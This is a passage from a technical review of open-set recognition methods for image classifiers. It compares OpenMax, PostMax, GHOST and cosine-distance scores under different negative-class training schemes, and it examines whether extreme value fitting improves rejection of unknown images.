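On CIFAR, training with negative classes helps so much that the choice of score hardly matters. On CIFAR+50, training with a garbage class raises MSP's AUROC from 91.6% to 98.4%, and after outlier exposure all five scores lie between 98.2% and 98.3%. Scoring the garbage-class network with OpenMax instead of MSP lowers its AUROC to 96.9%.

ImageNet gives a different picture when the negative classes resemble the known ones. These are the AUROC scores on P3, in percent:

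| | Ordinary | Garbage class | Outlier exposure | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.4 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| OpenMax | 86.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| Max-logit | 87.7 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| PostMax | 88.7 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| GHOST | 88.6 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 88.4 |

With ordinary training, PostMax is the best score and OpenMax ties for last. PostMax becomes the worst with objectosphere training, while OpenMax beats max-logit but still only matches MSP, so it hasn't become much more useful.

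The chosen settings explain why OpenMax matches MSP so closely. For outlier exposure and objectosphere, the search selected a tail size of 10, the smallest available, on all three ImageNet protocols. This in effect almost disabled the Weibull fit, as a tail size of 10 had in the 2024 grid. For the similar EOS networks, Bisgin and colleagues had selected tail sizes of 250 or 500, but their selection measure favoured settings that could reach a very low FPR.

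Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to what they call magnitude collapse. Outlier exposure indirectly trains the network to give negative images short feature vectors, because short vectors produce small logits and therefore the nearly equal probabilities that the loss favors. Objectosphere trains the network to shorten these vectors directly. If a negative class looks like a known class, the network shortens the vectors of both. Known images then end up near the origin with negative and unknown ones, and no postprocessor can fully separate them, though scores that rely on vector length are affected most.

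They checked this explanation with handwritten characters, using the ten digits as known classes, the letters a to m as negative classes and n to z as unknown classes. The letters "i" and "l" can look like a 1, while "g" and "q" can look like a 9. At the threshold chosen on validation data, the objectosphere network accepted and correctly labelled only 58.1% to 88.7% of the 1s, depending on the score, compared with 94.1% to 97.6% with ordinary training. For each digit other than 1 and 9, the objectosphere network accepted and correctly labelled at least 97.7%.

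On P3, networks trained with outlier exposure or objectosphere also had lower CCRs for classes with short feature vectors. Vector length explained up to 38% of the variation between classes.

The garbage class avoids most of this because it gives negative images a class of their own, and the network needs long vectors to be confident about any class. Let C be the number of outputs and δ the top class's lead over the runner-up per unit of vector length. The top class is then certain to have a probability above 1 − ε if the vector is longer than

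(log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(C − 1)) / δ

P3 has 152 outputs with a garbage class, so a 7.2 lead of the top logit over the second guarantees a probability of at least 90%. If δ is 0.5, the vector needs a length of about 14 to produce that lead. This shows why training rewards length, although a shorter vector can also give a high probability if the other logits are low enough.

A garbage class also doesn't fully protect classes with close lookalikes. In the handwriting test, its CCR for the 1s ranged from 67.0% to 94.8%, which isn't surprising because a handwritten "l" can be indistinguishable from a 1.

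The damage from magnitude collapse also depends on the measure. With MSP on P3, objectosphere has the same area under the CCR–FPR curve as ordinary training (78.1%) and a higher AUROC. But its accuracy on known classes is lower (84.9% versus 85.7%), as is its operational open-set accuracy, which uses one threshold fixed on validation data (75.2% versus 78.2%).

A fixed threshold can also reduce accuracy with the garbage class. On P2, training with this class raises MSP's AUROC from 80.1% to 84.5% but lowers its operational accuracy from 76.4% to 65.2%. The validation images come from the negative classes used in training, which this network has learned to reject easily. A lenient threshold therefore performs well on validation data but accepts too many truly unknown images. On the same network, OpenMax reaches 78.8% operational accuracy, its largest gain over MSP on this measure, but max-logit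 reaches 79.7%.

On each ImageNet protocol, combining a garbage class with GHOST or PostMax gives the best AUROC and the largest area. Bisgin and colleagues had almost always found EOS better than a garbage class. Part of this reversal may come from a change in weighting, because they gave each negative image much less weight in the garbage-class loss and the 2026 version does not.

### A transformer instead of a ResNet

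Van den Bergh and colleagues repeated the P2 experiments with Swin-B, a transformer trained for 300 epochs, to check whether these patterns depend on the ResNet design. Relative performance was similar. A garbage class combined with max-logit, PostMax or GHOST again did best, and outlier exposure and objectosphere fell below ordinary training when all three used MSP. Absolute performance was lower, probably because P2 contains too few images to train such a large model well. ARPL's training also became unstable. They draw no separate conclusion about OpenMax from these runs, but max-logit had already clearly beaten it on P2.

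## Keeping the score and removing the extreme value fit

In most of the 2026 ImageNet tests, both PostMax and GHOST beat OpenMax. PostMax includes an extreme value fit and GHOST doesn't, so their similar results are a first hint that the fit isn't what matters. A cleaner test would use one network to compare a threshold on the distance to the class mean with a threshold on the Weibull probability of that distance. No published study of OpenMax seems to have made exactly this comparison.

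Three papers by Boult and colleagues come close to keeping the score and removing the extreme value fit, but their methods change both the score that a system thresholds and what, if anything, they fit to it. The same four people wrote the PostMax and GHOST papers, and three of them wrote *COSTARR* with Walter Scheirer.

### PostMax divides first and fits afterwards

Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, a 2024 conference paper, use one class of a vision transformer to illustrate how much longer the feature vectors of unknown images can be. The vectors of 20 known images had an average length of 3.48. For unknown images that the network put in the same class, the average was between 5.26 and 5.92, depending on the dataset. Many small, irrelevant features can add up to a large logit this way. PostMax tries to correct for it:

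1. For each correctly classified training image, divide the largest logit by the length of the feature vector.
2. Pool these ratios across all classes and fit one generalised Pareto distribution, which extreme value theory uses for values above a high cutoff.
3. For a new image, compute the same ratio x and use the fitted cumulative distribution function F(x) as the score.
4. Reject the image if F(x) is below a threshold.

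In the example class, the ratio averaged 2.64 for known images and between 1.49 and 1.84 for unknown ones. Multiplying these ratios by the average lengths gives raw logits of about 9 for the known images and 8 to 10 for the unknown ones, so dividing by length separates two groups that the raw logits hardly separate.

The Pareto function has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ:

F(x) = 1 − (1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

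With made-up values of μ = 1, σ = 1 and ξ = −0.2, an image with a ratio of 2.64 gets a score of 0.86 and one with a ratio of 1.8 gets 0.58. A threshold of 0.7 on the score accepts the first image and rejects the second, as does a threshold of 2.07 on the ratio. The two rules agree on every other image too, because F rises with the ratio and all classes use the same curve. Replacing the score with the ratio therefore can't change AUROC or the CCR–FPR curve, apart from the effect of ties. Ties arise because F is 0 for every ratio below μ and, when ξ is negative, 1 for every ratio above an upper limit (6 in this example).

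The fit can't affect operational open-set accuracy either, although Cruz and colleagues introduced that measure in the same paper. The measure uses the best threshold among the validation images' scores. With or without the fit, that threshold would be the same image's score, so the system would make the same decisions on the test set.

PostMax has no tail size to tune because its "tail" starts at the smallest ratio among the correctly classified training images. The fitted distribution therefore describes the ratios of all those images, not just the extremes that extreme value theory covers.

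In their ablation, Cruz and colleagues replaced the usual vector length with the sum of the absolute feature values or with the largest one, and performance hardly changed. They removed neither the division nor the Pareto fit. Their max-logit baseline fills most of this gap, since it is the same logit with neither step. Because the fit can't reorder images, the gain in AUROC from max-logit to PostMax comes from the division, again apart from ties. These are the AUROC scores, in percent, for Hiera-H, a transformer, and ConvNeXtV2-H, a convolutional network:

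| Unknown images | Hiera-H: MSP | Hiera-H: max-logit | Hiera-H: PostMax | ConvNeXtV2-H: MSP | ConvNeXtV2-H: max-logit | ConvNeXtV2-H: PostMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 92 | 88 | 96 | 91 | 90 | 95 |
| NINCO | 83 | 79 | 87 | 83 | 82 | 86 |
| OpenImage-O | 88 | 80 | 95 | 88 | 87 | 94 |
| Textures | 88 | 86 | 93 | 87 | 88 | 91 |
| Dissimilar ImageNet classes | 79 | 72 | 86 | 79 | 75 | 85 |

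Across all seven datasets in the paper, the division adds 7 to 15 points on Hiera-H and 3 to 10 on ConvNeXtV2-H.

PostMax doesn't help every network. In *COSTARR*, it has an AUROC of 72.2% on NINCO with a ResNet-50, slightly below max-logit (72.9%) and well below MSP (76.8%). Cruz and colleagues suggest replacing the division with a multiplication if a preliminary test shows that unknown images have shorter vectors. But that test needs unknown images, so PostMax may need them even though its fit uses only known ones.

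*A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), which predates PostMax, fits no distribution. PostMax removes only the feature vector's length from the logit, while the earlier method also removes the weight vector's length, leaving the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It also replaces the weight vector with the class mean, which improved detection in its experiments.

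### The raw distance to the class mean

The later version of OpenMax also uses the cosine to the class mean, fitting its Weibull distributions to one minus that cosine. An ablation in *COSTARR* measures how well the cosine works by itself.

The full COSTARR method multiplies each feature by the class's weight for it and joins these products with the original features into one vector. It then takes the cosine between that vector and its class average, and multiplies the result by a rescaled largest logit. One stripped-down version uses only the features. It assigns an image to the class whose mean has the highest cosine and thresholds that cosine, without a Weibull, a tail size, a logit or per-class scaling.

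The table gives the area under the CCR–FPR curve, in percent:

| Network and unknown images | MSP | Max-logit | PostMax | Cosine to class mean | Full COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, NINCO | 66.4 | 62.5 | 62.4 | 68.1 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-50, OpenImage-O | 70.3 | 66.1 | 73.0 | 73.6 | 76.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H, NINCO | 75.4 | 73.5 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H, OpenImage-O | 79.1 | 77.1 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 83.1 |
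| Hiera-H, NINCO | 76.0 | 70.6 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Hiera-H, OpenImage-O | 78.8 | 71.5 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 |

The ablation covers 12 combinations of network and dataset, counting iNaturalist and textures. The plain cosine beats MSP and max-logit in all of them. It also beats PostMax in 11 and ties in the other, though several of those leads are under half a point. Rabinowitz, Cruz and their colleagues had no reason to favor the plain cosine, since they included it to show that the full method is better.

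This is the best evidence so far on the plain distance threshold, which most OpenMax comparisons leave out. A single cutoff on the cosine worked well here across 1,000 classes, although Bendale and Boult had objected to using one cutoff for every class. Scaling each class separately might have improved the results further.

The ablation doesn't include OpenMax, so it can't show how a Weibull fit would have performed on these networks. The 2026 study can be compared with it only indirectly. In that study, OpenMax with cosine distance had a smaller area under the CCR–FPR curve than PostMax on all three ImageNet protocols, whereas in the ablation the raw cosine at least matches PostMax. However, the networks and the unknown images differ, and OpenMax also combines the distance with the logits and can change the label. Any of these differences could matter more than the Weibull fit.

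Changing the quantity can have a far larger effect than any measured for a fit. When the COSTARR team thresholded only the products of features and weights, the area on NINCO fell to 36.5% with ResNet-50 but was still 80.7% with Hiera-H. Lyu and colleagues' MetaMax, which keeps a Weibull fit but changes the quantity it is fitted to, also suggests that the choice of quantity matters more than the accuracy of the fit.

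### GHOST scales each feature instead of fitting a tail

GHOST keeps OpenMax's idea of a separate model for each class but doesn't single out the most distant training images. Rabinowitz and colleagues compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature over the correctly classified training images of each class. For a new image, they take the class k with the largest logit, z_k, and add up how far each feature φ_d deviates from its mean, in standard deviations:

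s = Σ_d |φ_d − μ_k,d| / σ_k,d

The score is γ = z_k / s, and they threshold it directly, without converting it to a probability.

Suppose a class has two features with means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. The inputs (2.5, 1) and (2, 1.5) both lie at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from the class mean. But s is 1 for the first and 5 for the second, because the second feature normally varies little. If both inputs have a logit of 10, their scores are 10 and 2. If OpenMax uses Euclidean distance, it can't make this distinction, because it reduces each vector to a single distance before it fits anything.

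The next table shows results for the vision transformer MAE-H. AUROC is in percent, and the last three columns measure how unevenly the methods treat the known classes (lower is better).

| Unknown images | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: max-logit | AUROC: GHOST | Unevenness: MSP | Unevenness: max-logit | Unevenness: GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar ImageNet classes | 80 | 75 | 84 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
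| Similar ImageNet classes | 75 | 71 | 81 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| NINCO | 83 | 79 | 91 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| OpenImage-O | 87 | 82 | 95 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

GHOST leads max-logit by 9 to 13 points of AUROC here, and by 7 or 8 on ConvNeXtV2-H. Its advantage is smaller on some other networks, and with DenseNet-121, an older design, max-logit beats it by 79% to 77% on the dissimilar ImageNet classes. A nearest-neighbour score, which like max-logit needs no distribution, beats GHOST on those classes with MAE-H (86% to 84%) but loses to it on NINCO (84% to 91%).

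These results include no extreme value methods. Rabinowitz and colleagues instead cite Bisgin and colleagues for the claim that OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine are less effective than some simple baselines. That claim is too broad for OpenMax, which beat both MSP and max-logit at strict thresholds on P1 in the 2024 study. Cruz and colleagues likewise left both extreme value methods out of their PostMax tests because they considered them "much worse", but they gave no figures. The direct evidence that GHOST outperforms OpenMax comes from the ImageNet tests by van den Bergh and colleagues.

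GHOST stands for "Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique", and Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether each feature in each class follows a normal distribution. For MAE-H, 2.79% of 1.28 million tests rejected normality, which they describe as expected at 95% confidence. But their correction for multiple testing limits the chance of even one false rejection to 5%, so most of the roughly 36,000 rejections are real departures from normality.

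Departures from the Gaussian hypothesis needn't matter for GHOST, because its score uses only means and standard deviations and never evaluates a Gaussian probability. The hypothesis was rejected least often for Swin-T (0.56%), a smaller transformer, and most often for DenseNet-121 (8.27%), yet GHOST led MSP on NINCO by 3 points with both networks. With MAE-H, it led by 8 points. These results suggest that GHOST works because it standardises the features, though the Gaussian hypothesis may have inspired it.

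Far from the data, GHOST has a weakness that a Weibull fit on Euclidean distance avoids. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that their score is consistent with open space risk theory because it falls as an input moves away from the mean. This holds if the logit stays fixed, but the logit can grow too. Take one feature with a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a logit of five times the feature. The score is 5 when the feature is 4, 2.8 when it is 20 and 2.5 when it is 200, and it stays above 2.5 however large the feature gets. A threshold of 2 would accept all of these inputs. The formal guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to GHOST, though real unknown images may never lie that far out.

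### Fairness across classes

A threshold that works well on average can reject most images of some known classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues measure this unevenness by setting the threshold at an FPR of 10%, computing each known class's CCR, and dividing the standard deviation of these rates by their mean. With a mean CCR of 75%, for example, an unevenness of 0.17 means a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, and 0.52 means 39 points.

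GHOST has the lowest unevenness for all four sets of unknown images in the table. Its better overall performance could explain some of this, because a higher average CCR lowers the ratio even if the spread stays the same. The DenseNet-121 results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. On the dissimilar ImageNet classes, GHOST has a smaller area under the CCR–FPR curve than max-logit (0.61 versus 0.64) but still has lower unevenness (0.38 versus 0.51).

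The likely cause is that GHOST measures deviations relative to the normal spread of each class, so it doesn't penalise varied classes. OpenMax also scales each class separately and might bring a similar benefit, as might max-logit with a different cutoff for each class. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested neither, so their results support scaling by class but don't establish which kind is best.

### What a fit could still be good for

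The fit may still be useful for turning a raw score into something easier to interpret and threshold. *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (2021), a study of radio transmitters, makes this case, arguing that thresholds set by hand inevitably lead to errors, whereas extreme value theory can estimate them from the data and remove the influence of outliers. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue instead that a single outlier can dominate a Weibull fit. The radio study also fits the 20 largest distances, so a number chosen by hand still affects its threshold.

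Cruz and colleagues prefer the Pareto output to a raw logit because it is a probability with a theoretical basis. If the fit were perfect, a PostMax score would be a percentile. A score of 0.05 would mean that 5% of correctly classified training images have a lower ratio, not that the image has a 5% chance of belonging to a known class, and half of all known images should score below 0.5. The chance that an image is known also depends on how common unknown images are and how they score, neither of which can be estimated from known images alone.

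OpenMax's probabilities are even harder to interpret because they depend on the tail size. In the ImageNet class with 1,224 usable training images, roughly 10 images, or 0.8% of the class, lie beyond the distance where the outlier probability reaches 0.5 if the tail size is 20. If the tail size is 1,000, about 41% do. The same probability can also correspond to different percentiles in different classes, since a fixed tail size covers a larger share of a small class. Using percentiles directly would avoid both problems.

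Separate thresholds for each class don't require fitting a distribution. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) replaces an existing detector's single threshold with one for each predicted class. A simple version for OpenMax would set each class's cutoff at the 95th percentile of the distances of its held-out images. The system would then accept about 95% of new images from each class, if they resemble the held-out images.

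The main drawback is noise in small classes. With n held-out images and a target acceptance rate q, the true rate has a standard error of about √(q(1 − q)/n). For a target of 95%, that is 3 percentage points with 50 images and 0.7 points with 1,000. A fit with roughly the right shape can reduce this noise, but a badly chosen tail size can add error.

**Choosing an operating point without unknown examples** would be the most useful benefit, but the PostMax paper doesn't test it. Cruz and colleagues choose the threshold with a second set of images that stand in for the unknown ones, and use the same procedure for MSP and max-logit. The choice of stand-ins can matter more than the score. These are the *COSTARR* results for a ResNet-50, with iNaturalist as the unknown images:

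| | AUROC | Operational accuracy, OpenImage-O as stand-in | Operational accuracy, similar ImageNet classes as stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 74.5% | 70.2% |
| PostMax | 88.2% | 76.2% | 57.1% |

PostMax ranks the images better than MSP, but with the second set of stand-ins it is 13 points less accurate. Producing probabilities didn't prevent a bad threshold. The drop is much smaller on the newer networks, at 2.6 points for ConvNeXt-L.

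PostMax has an advantage when rejecting unknown images matters much more than accepting known ones. Cruz and colleagues gave known images a weight of only 17% when they chose the thresholds for Hiera-H. MSP and max-logit then both had an average accuracy of 0.53 over the test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A system that rejected everything would get almost exactly these numbers, because unknown images make up 53% of a test set on average. PostMax averaged 0.66, so it was still correctly accepting some known images, but the raw ratio would have led to the same decisions without the extreme value fit.

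Setting a threshold requires neither unknown images nor a fitted tail. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) uses the quantiles of the training scores and rejects inputs whose likelihood is unusually low or high. This would be easy for PostMax because it pools the ratios of all the training images. With around a million ratios, counting gives the 5th percentile almost exactly, while a three-parameter curve can only approximate it.

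*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) sets its rejection threshold using known images that the classifier gets wrong in place of unknown ones. This threshold was stricter than the best one in every test, so it rejected more known images than necessary. The WiFi-device study also set its thresholds without unknown devices, and the Weibull fit gave OpenMax no visible advantage over MSP in that study.

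A fitted tail is more useful than counting for setting a cutoff that very few known images exceed. With 200 images in a class, counting can't locate the distance that only one in 1,000 exceeds, but a fitted curve can estimate it. Open-set systems rarely use a cutoff that extreme. On P1 in the 2026 study, OpenMax had to reject about 16% of the known images it would otherwise have labelled correctly to bring the FPR down to 1%. A cutoff that rejects one known image in six lies well inside the training data, and 50 held-out images are enough to set its rejection rate to within about 5 percentage points.
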